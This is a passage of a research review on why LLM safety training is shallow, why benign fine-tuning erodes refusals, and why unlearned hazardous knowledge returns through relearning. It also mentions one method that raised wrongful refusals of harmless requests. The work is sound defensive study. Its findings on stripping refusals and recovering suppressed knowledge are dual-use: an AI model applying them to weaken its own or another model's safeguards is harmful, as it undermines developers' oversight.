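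This explanation seems incomplete. Pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss, and models still learn to predict text late in a document. A transformer also has no separate weights for late tokens that training could neglect. Lyu and colleagues' explanation avoids both problems because it depends on what the base model has already learned.

Bach and colleagues also found that most of the tokens the base model still favored more than the tuned one did were punctuation, formatting and common words. Few were explicitly harmful. Some of the KL divergence between a base model and its tuned version therefore reflects style, so the measure doesn't isolate safety.

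### Training methods that reach further

If safety training is shallow because of how the examples are built, different examples should make it deeper. Qi and colleagues trained models on responses that start badly and then turn into a refusal. A base model wouldn't expect that turn, so training has something to change after the opening. Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained to recover near the start of a response was less reliable at recovering later on. Training it to recover at random positions helped with both early and late recovery. As an alternative to deeper training, Qi and colleagues also proposed protecting the opening tokens from change during later fine-tuning.

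A different training schedule can also strengthen the effect on later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, or 2.7 times as much. Suppression over the whole response rose about threefold, so the staged version strengthened the effect throughout the response without shifting it toward later tokens.

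Reinforcement learning can reward a model for what it writes throughout a response. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models that reason in writing before they answer. The rewards were for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content in both the reasoning and the answer, keeping the two consistent, and giving useful advice. The KL divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but stayed low on general data, so the training hadn't changed everything the models wrote. Some of the sustained divergence probably comes from a new format, because a warm-up stage had taught the models a fixed sequence of assessing, justifying and refusing.

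In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the change concentrated. Their models assess the user's intent, write a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. One version of the training rewards the model if its decision in the last turn of a conversation is correct and a reply follows. This training caused a divergence that was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply.

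The method worked well despite its small reach. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average share of safe responses on five tests with multi-turn conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. The new format without the training raised it only to 66.3%. However, the trained model also wrongly refused 20.4% of the harmless requests on one test, up from 10.0%. In another version, Ma and colleagues trained the model only on the text up to the decision, not the reply. This made the model more robust, but it also refused somewhat more harmless requests. A change to a few tokens can therefore protect a whole response if the rest of the response depends on those tokens.

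### Does lateness make training shallow?

There is little sign that larger changes near the output are specific to post-training. Billa's runs all started from pretrained models, and change grew toward the output even in runs that continued the pretraining objective on Wikipedia text. The pattern therefore doesn't require a new objective, though the objective does affect how steep it is. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper for objectives whose gradients were less like those of pretraining. In GPT-2, for example, the average slope was 0.47 for next-token prediction and 0.87 for the most distant objective. Billa didn't measure how change is distributed across layers early in pretraining, when gradients may also be larger near the output, so the pattern could be a general feature of training deep networks.

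Behaviors learned late also differ widely in their depth. In Tülu 3, Sharma and Trivedi had to replace activations 88% of the way through the model to halve the effect of fine-tuning on refusals. The model's trained resistance to simply agreeing with the user was gone by around 25%. In a small model that researchers had trained to give a hidden response to a trigger phrase, the response persisted until about 55% and disappeared by 77%. These differences suggest that depth doesn't depend only on how late a behavior is learned.

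Timing probably matters more for tokens. According to Lyu and colleagues, later tokens change little because the base model has already learned how refusals continue. A model trained on the same refusals at the very start of pretraining would have to learn all their tokens, not just the openings. The training objective and the examples also matter. The models in *SAVeR²* and *ShallowDefend* received their safety training late too, but it changed their predictions well beyond the first few tokens.

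KL divergence from the base model wouldn't work as the measure in the clean test described earlier, because a model that learned refusals early in pretraining has no fluent version from just before safety training. Researchers would need to compare it with another model trained on the same data without the refusals.

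## Why does later fine-tuning erode safety training?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo much of a model's safety training, mainly by weakening the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. The damage depends heavily on the data and the training settings. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions was enough to get around its safety training. Researchers have since proposed three main explanations. Models may retain what they learned from large datasets better than from small ones, fine-tuning may gradually come to change the weights that safety depends on, or it may directly disturb a few directions that encode the safety training. None of these explanations requires the safety training to have come late.

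### How much safety do models lose?

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained most versions with LoRA on 1,600 examples and measured how often each helped with harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 helped with 0.7% of these requests before fine-tuning. It helped with 34% to 59% after training on general or coding instructions, but with at most 1.4% after training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions.

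The other models showed a similar split. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with example answers, raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Training on mathematics problems raised it that much only in OLMo 2, by 23 to 35 points. Alpaca may have had a larger effect because general instructions teach a model to start helping with whatever the user asks, while mathematics problems mostly teach it how to answer mathematics problems.

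Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measured general ability in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned two chat models for five passes over 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The knowledge scores below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Model and method | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | Knowledge score before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
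|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 examples reduced both models' safety far more than their knowledge, but Llama 3.1 still lost 31% of its margin over guessing on the knowledge test. With 5,000 examples, it lost 93% of that margin, while its rate of harmful answers was slightly lower than after 100. So fine-tuning all the weights with these settings also destroyed abilities from pretraining, but this took more data than eroding safety did.

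LoRA preserved both safety and knowledge much better, but the comparison isn't exact because Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and larger batches for LoRA. With 100 examples, LoRA training also lasted only about 20 steps.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may no longer represent them as harmful, or it may still do so and comply anyway. To distinguish these cases, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes for harmfulness on each original chat model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply begins. The few formatting tokens between these positions mark the start of the assistant's turn.

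The probes applied at the end of the request separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions. The gap between the two groups, relative to the spread within them, was 97% to 113% of its original size. This held even for a version that helped with 91.7% of harmful requests.

Measured just before the reply, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The gap tended to be smaller in versions where compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests it went on to help with had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

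Part of this shift is rearranged information that the old probes missed, since newly trained probes recovered 67% of the original gap before the reply. Fine-tuning also disturbs more than harmfulness information at this position, because a probe for request length lost separation there too. On harmful and harmless requests from new sources, the probes worked less well to begin with, and the versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the gap at the end of the request. These correlations don't prove that the shift before the reply causes the model to comply, but they are consistent with a strong harmfulness feature that is weakly connected to refusal.

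Refusals also come back quickly. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 benign ones. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples. The result from starting the reply this way is weaker evidence, because even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun.

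Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the last layer. When they copied the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the start of the reply, they recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would restore the refusal wherever the damage occurred.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models drift back toward their pretraining behavior, a tendency they call elasticity, because pretraining used so much more data. Their central claim is that when new training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size.

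A simple counting model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's answer to each type of request matches the proportions in all its training data. An earlier dataset gave n examples of one answer to a type of request, and fine-tuning then adds m examples of a different answer. The probability of the original answer falls from 1 to n/(n + m), so the loss on the earlier dataset rises by:

change in loss = ln(1 + m/n) ≈ m ÷ n

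Suppose pretraining supplied 1,000,000 examples of one type of request, and safety training supplied 1,000 of another. If fine-tuning adds 10 conflicting examples of each type, the loss rises by about 0.00001 on the pretraining data and 0.01 on the safety data. The rise is 1,000 times larger on the safety data, which are 1,000 times smaller, so the size of each dataset multiplied by its change in loss is about 10.

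Ji and colleagues prove a more general version for datasets in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare. They compare the result to two springs joined end to end, where each dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness. The same force stretches both springs, but the stiffer one stretches less.

This theorem ignores the order of training because it treats the model as trained on the pretraining, safety and fine-tuning data jointly. Its result would be the same if safety training had come first. In the theorem, safety training erodes because there is little safety data, not because it comes late. But developers usually fine-tune on the new data alone, so the earlier data no longer affect the weight updates, however much there was. This may be why Llama 3.1 could lose nearly all its measured knowledge after 5,000 examples, although the theorem suggests that a disturbance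 so small relative to pretraining should have had little effect.

In one of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for "resistance", a pull back toward pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, saving three successive checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. For Llama 3 on safety data, the loss between the first and third checkpoints was 0.228 going backward and 0.271 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints may also have written more predictable answers, which would lower the loss without any such pull.

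One experiment tested for "rebound" by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster during the unsafe training before leveling off. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (tested from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

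These tests used data that directly opposed the earlier training, so they are weak evidence about benign fine-tuning. Their results also fit poorly with the spring law, under which behavior learned from a larger safety dataset should change less. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, more safety training did help against benign fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 85.7% of the time if it had received 256 extra safety examples beforehand, and 59.6% if it had received 10,000.

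Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether benign fine-tuning really moves a model back toward pretraining. From Dolly, another set of general instructions, they selected 3,000 examples at a time according to the size of the gradient each produced. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were:

| Examples used | Harmful answers | KL divergence from the pretrained model | KL divergence from the original chat model |
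|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Moderate gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The versions closest to the pretrained model were the least safe, as elasticity predicts, and the order was the same for a Qwen model. But larger gradients also move a model further, so the result could reflect the size of the change more than a specific tendency to return toward the pretrained model. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients with the direction from the chat model's weights back to the pretrained weights. They found only a slight difference between the groups in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

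### Curvature

Elasticity does not explain why fine-tuning would change the weights that matter for safety. A model has billions of weights, and if safety depends on only a few directions in the space of those weights, a random update would barely move the model along them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can start out perpendicular to the safety directions and still bend toward them. They assume that the model begins at its best possible point for safety, so that any small move along a safety direction does damage. They then set three conditions:

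- Safety depends on a few sharply curved directions. "Sharply curved" means that small moves along them change the model's answers a great deal.
- The first fine-tuning step is almost perpendicular to those directions.
- As fine-tuning proceeds, its gradient turns toward them.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how the third condition works. Let y be the safety direction, and let the loss on the fine-tuning task be:

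fine-tuning loss = −x − bxy

At the starting point, where x and y are both 0, only a change in x lowers the loss, so training leaves y alone. But once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about bt²/2. If λ is the curvature along y, the damage to safety is:

damage ≈ λy²/2 = λb²t⁴/8

With b = 0.2 and λ = 100, the damage is 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If the update had pointed partly along y from the start, y would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would have multiplied the damage by only 4.

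Springer and colleagues prove that the damage early in training has a lower bound with the same fourth-power growth in large models that meet the three conditions. The result depends on those conditions, although they call the damage inevitable. Their experiments support the first condition. Using 100 safe replies, they estimated how sensitive a model's outputs were to changes in its weights, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. They did not measure how the gradient turns or test the growth law.

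The growth law is hard to reconcile with one of Cao and colleagues' measurements. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. If damage grew with the fourth power of time throughout, those 25 steps would cause only 1/4,096 of the total. Compliance isn't the same measure as the damage in the theorem, but any period of fourth-power growth must have ended very early.

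The main test of the theory's predictions uses an overlap score, which measures how far the finished fine-tuning update extends along the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on seven datasets. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones, though it missed a set of Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety. With LoRA, it didn't track harmfulness clearly. Since the score depends only on where the update ends up, a high value could mean that the path bent toward the sensitive directions or that it pointed along them from the start.

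Guo and colleagues' measurements also complicate the idea that safety training leaves a model in a sharply curved region. Extra safety training reduced the curvature for refusals about 100-fold in most layers. After benign fine-tuning, it rose again by a factor of 11.2 in one part of the last layer. They treat this increase as the cause of the fragility, but it could equally be a symptom. They calculated curvature from the gradients of example refusals, and a refusal to which the model already assigns a high probability produces almost no gradient. Safety training therefore lowers the measured curvature by making refusals more likely, and fine-tuning raises it by making them less likely.

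### Overlap with the safety update

The third, more direct explanation is that fine-tuning changes some of the same directions that safety training used, which cancels or outweighs part of the safety update. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training and found the strongest output directions of that difference in each weight matrix. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, keeping only six of these directions preserved almost all of the safety.

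To track what fine-tuning does to this safety subspace, they calculate the share of an update M that lies inside it:

R(M) = ‖part of M inside the safety subspace‖ ÷ ‖M‖

If S is the safety update and F is the later fine-tuning update, their before-and-after ratio is:

ratio = R(S + F) ÷ R(S)

The ratio was below 1 in every run, and models with a higher ratio tended to lose less safety. Perin and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace, but the ratio can fall even if fine-tuning changes nothing inside it. Suppose S has a length of 1, with a component of 0.8 inside the subspace and 0.6 outside, so R(S) is 0.8. Now add an F of length 1 that lies entirely outside the subspace and is perpendicular to S. The combined update has a length of about 1.41, so R(S + F) is 0.8 ÷ 1.41 = 0.57. The ratio drops to 0.57 ÷ 0.8 = 0.71, although the component inside the safety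 subspace still has a length of 0.8.

Their method for protecting a model, low-rank extrapolation or LoX, is a stronger test because it changes the safety component directly. It needs no training. It adds an extra multiple, α, of the part of S inside the safety subspace:

new weights = base weights + S + α × (part of S inside the safety subspace)

With α = 1.25, that part becomes 2.25 times as large. Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 2 model with and without this change:

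| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly instructions | 52% | 7% |
| Examples meant to make the model fully obedient | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 63% | 9% |

The model learned mathematics almost as well with LoX, scoring 36.5% instead of 37.1%. But for a Mistral model fine-tuned on Alpaca, LoX lowered harmful answers only from 69% to 66%. In a Llama 2 model with about a third as much safety training, it raised harmful answers under the obedience attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. If α is too large, the model writes nonsense.

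LoX's success is what we would expect if the connection from harmfulness to refusal were too small, since a larger connection takes more fine-tuning to cancel. But LoX also moves the model further from the point where it stops refusing, which would help however fine-tuning erodes safety training. The result is therefore stronger evidence that safety depends on a few directions than it is for any particular account of how fine-tuning disturbs them.

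Results from protecting those directions during fine-tuning provide some further support. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that preserving the geometry of refusal while a model learns mathematics kept two models much safer than standard LoRA did. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, lost substantial safety under standard LoRA. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the same model lost almost none after LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset, so the need for protection seems to depend on the training settings.

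### Training choices that preserve safety

Safety researchers often choose fine-tuning settings without checking whether they suit the task. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that most experiments are run only once, with one fixed setting, and that few studies had examined the learning rate or optimizer. Some of the reported damage to safety may therefore come from settings that no careful developer would use.

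In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on mathematics, science and reading comprehension. They measured accuracy and safety after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally increased in the first one or two passes and then declined. By the last pass, when accuracy was usually highest, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, became less safe on average.

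They also found that some apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word often did the same when asked a harmful question, and the automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. However, all four tasks had checkable answers, so the study did not cover the open-ended instructions that did the most damage in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The results are therefore more reassuring for a developer building a mathematics tutor than for one adapting a general assistant.

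The learning rate also affects how well defenses work. According to *AsFT* (2025), two defenses that add safety examples to the fine-tuning data work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. AsFT restricts updates that lead away from the direction of the original safety training, and it kept the rate of harmful answers low over a wider range. LoX, by contrast, stopped helping on mathematics problems at the highest learning rate that Perin and colleagues tried.

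Developers can also limit the damage by choosing different training examples or a different optimizer. When Bach and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on four tasks in turn, keeping only the examples with moderate gradients reduced harmful answers from 16.6% to 6.0%. Guo and colleagues tried an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss. When they trained Qwen2.5 on 100 Alpaca examples, it reduced harmful answers from 63.6% to 32.7%, but after 5,000 examples the model was no safer than with ordinary training.

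Reinforcement learning may preserve safety better than supervised fine-tuning because the model trains on its own replies. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied training with automatically checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. In their theory, such training makes each kind of reply more or less likely according to how often it succeeds:

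new probability ∝ old probability × exp(success rate ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If unsafe replies succeed as often as safe ones, this reweighting does not change the share of replies that are unsafe.

On average, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. These averages exaggerate the contrast because some of the reinforcement learning runs started from base models that had little safety training to lose. The fairest comparison is among versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. On the largest safety test, the model gave harmful replies to 9.9% of requests before further training and 15.7% after reinforcement learning. Two versions with supervised fine-tuning gave harmful replies to 27.5% and 50.3%. Reinforcement learning made the model somewhat less safe on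 that test but hardly changed its results on the four smaller ones. Other groups had built the supervised versions with their own data, so the training method wasn't the only difference.

### Late knowledge compared with late refusals

If learning a behavior late made it fragile, benign fine-tuning should also erase other things a model learned late. Guo and colleagues tested this by teaching chat models science questions or news articles and then fine-tuning them on 100 Alpaca examples. Scores on that material fell much less than safety did. Llama 3.1's score on the science questions, for example, fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

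Most of these results are weak evidence about late learning, however, because the models already knew the material. Llama 3.1 scored 92.6% on the science questions before it was taught the material. The clearest case of late learning is Qwen2.5 on the news articles. Teaching raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples lowered it only to 37.9, so it kept about 80% of the gain. The same fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to about 70% in Qwen2.5 models with extra safety training.

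This is a single comparison, but it suggests that learning something late in training isn't enough to make it easy to lose. Refusals may be easier to lose because many of them depend on a shared direction, so one change to that direction can undo them all, whereas facts from different news articles have less in common. Alpaca also trains a model to comply with requests, which conflicts with refusing but not with remembering the news.

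## Why does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearned knowledge comes back because most unlearning hides knowledge without removing it from the weights. Developers use unlearning when a finished model contains information it shouldn't, such as private details about people or facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. Filtering such material out of the pretraining data would be more thorough, but would require retraining the model from the start. Unlearning takes much less compute because it adds only a short, late stage of training to a model that learned the knowledge early.

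A little more training can restore unlearned knowledge, a process researchers call relearning. In a typical case from *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), unlearning cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.8% to 38.9%, and 25 steps of relearning brought it back to 61.0%. A more selective unlearning method slowed the recovery, but accuracy still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

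### Training a model to forget

Most methods use two sets of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and the retain set stands for everything the model should keep. Training minimizes a weighted sum of a loss on each. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so each step makes the forget set less likely. Nothing in this loss tells training when to stop, and too much of it ruins the model.
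- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set like the worse replies in DPO. It pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but the push fades as the text becomes less likely.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. When the model reads text from the forget set, RMU moves the activations at a chosen layer toward a fixed random vector, so later layers receive noise in place of the information they need.

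The fading in NPO follows a simple formula. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push by:

weight = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start and falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before.

Redirecting activations can add a behavior as well as hide knowledge. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) moved a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's activations along a direction linked to truthfulness. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 55.7% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing, while the score on a truthfulness test rose from 28.2% to 34.1%. Using a random direction reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions just as much, but the truthfulness score barely changed.

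A model can satisfy any of these losses by no longer using the knowledge. A thin wrapper like the one in the letter-counting models would be enough.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A model that answers correctly after retraining may just have learned the facts again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) rule this out by splitting the facts to be unlearned into two sets, T and V. They apply unlearning to both sets, retrain the model on T alone, and test it on V. They choose facts so that learning T doesn't help the model guess V. For example, knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another. Any recovery on V must therefore come from information still in the weights.

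Their main measure compares the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V)

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" (2024) tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

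This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned because it includes correct guesses. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. If the original model scored 68%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 60%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower the recovery rate to 81%.

Low recovery wouldn't prove that the facts were gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might not recover any facts in V. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by teaching a model invented birthdays in the first half of its layers, then using only the second half to hide some and not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test still worked when only some facts were hidden, at least in this artificial case.

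Facts in V may return because unlearning blocks a route that many facts share. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) supports this idea by measuring how accessible unlearned knowledge remains inside the model. Models with higher accessibility scores before relearning tended to need fewer steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70) and to recover somewhat more (0.35). But prompting alone can't always unblock the route. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), only further training restored what a 6-billion-parameter model had unlearned through gradient ascent. Jailbreaks, other special prompts, examples in the prompt and lower numerical precision all failed.

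Relearning speed is harder to interpret than recovery on held-out facts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on a version with some rules deleted. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the deleted rules. The rules that were originally quickest to learn took longer to relearn than a fresh network took to learn them, because retraining first had to undo the suppression of those rules. Slow relearning can therefore reflect strong suppression of knowledge the network still has.

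### Which changes relearning reverses

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at where in the activations the reversal happens. They recorded an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's activations on the forget set and found their principal components. For each component, they then measured how far unlearning moved the activations and how much of that movement relearning reversed:

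recovery ratio = (movement back during relearning) ÷ (movement during unlearning)

Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the few components with the most variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Relearning reversed much less of the movement along components with little variance. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, a method that makes some activations perpendicular to their original values.

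Scale partly explains the first half of this finding. Xiao and colleagues theorize that the squared movement along a component is proportional to its variance, so a component with a hundredth of another's variance moves a tenth as far. But its normal spread is also a tenth as large, so unlearning moves both components equally relative to their spread.

The difference in recovery is more informative, and their theory predicts it too. With s² as a component's variance, T as the number of relearning steps and c as a constant:

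recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c × s² × T)

Suppose the product c × s² × T is 3 for one of the main components. Relearning then reverses 1 − exp(−3), or 95%, of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the product is 0.03 and relearning reverses only 3%. Reversing 95% of the change in that component would take 100 times as many steps.

The formula assumes, for simplicity, that activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights and that the relearning data vary along the same main components as the forget set. It implies that the minor components would eventually recover. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice they may not, because minor components mostly carry details of individual examples, so gradients from different examples point in different directions and largely cancel.

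If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it avoids the main components. To test this, they subtracted the activations' average and main components before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss depended on the minor components. They compared this with two existing techniques. One, called CIR, filters the main components out of the gradients. The other, SAM, is an optimizer that looks for flat regions of the loss. The table gives results on hazardous cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's split:

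| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU on minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking on minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
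| MLP Breaking with CIR, on minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

On its own, the minor-component loss helped little, lowering accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 for MLP Breaking. CIR lowered it by 18.6 points, and adding the minor-component loss to CIR lowered it by another 5.6. Combining CIR with SAM worked even better on these questions, but CIR with the minor-component loss worked better on hazardous biology and the years of historical events.

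Two further checks suggest that the choice of components matters. When Xiao and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning, adding the minor-component loss to CIR cut accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6%. When they subtracted the same number of middle-ranked components or random directions instead of the main components, accuracy after relearning was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone.

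Relearning reverses changes along high-variance directions more easily than changes along low-variance directions, which tend to last. In the earlier example with two features, a small push to the activations was enough to flip B, which had little variance. But under the formula above, training moves the activations more slowly along B's direction than along A's. A low-variance feature can thus be easy to disturb by pushing the activations directly but slow to change through training, so low variance doesn't always make something easy to remove. The formula only describes relearning on data similar to the forget set, not unrelated training.

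### Relearning from harmless data

Unlearned knowledge can return even when the new training data don't contain it. To study this, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR, which retrains models on texts at three levels of relevance to the unlearned material. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the texts were passages about Harry himself, passages about wizards and magic in general, and meaningless filler ("Lorem ipsum"). More relevant texts appeared to restore more of the unlearned knowledge.

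*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that relevant text's advantage over filler in restoring unlearned knowledge came largely from the way the texts were compared. The sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training steps. When each set got the same number of steps and was judged by its best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler brought back about as much knowledge as the passages about Harry.

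They propose that sentence form matters more than topic. To separate the two, they used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model that had learned all of them unlearned ten authors, and the researchers tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. They then retrained it on one of two sets:

- Other questions about the same ten authors, such as where one was born. These share the topic, and can even contain the author's name.
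- Questions asking for the full names of different authors. These share the form.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same kind of question brought the names back within a few steps, while retraining on the same authors brought back none. The form of the retraining data also mattered more than its topic for NPO and a third unlearning method.

The knowledge likely came back because unlearning suppressed the opening words of each answer more than the fact that followed. Every answer in the test gave the name after a phrase such as "The full name of the author is". During unlearning, the loss rose more on this shared phrase than on the names. Retraining on other authors made the phrase likely again, and the model then produced the names too. Unlearning here resembles safety training that mostly changes the opening of a reply.

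The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to reword the questions in many different ways before unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues did this, the model could no longer satisfy the unlearning objective by suppressing one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning, none of the names came back. The model's answers about the other authors also stayed closer to the correct ones, scoring 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 without the rewording.

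*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a more general account that is compatible with this one. Harmless text can restore an answer if its gradients affect the model's predictions in much the same way as gradients from the deleted text would. Yoon and colleagues found this alignment for questions of the same form. However, the theory covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning, such as knowledge of the invented authors.

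Sometimes a model recovers a fact as the training that hid it continues. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes cases in which fine-tuning on new facts first makes a model fail on old ones, because all its answers shift toward the new answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift goes away and the old answers return, even though the training data contains no old examples.

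### When resistance is only damage

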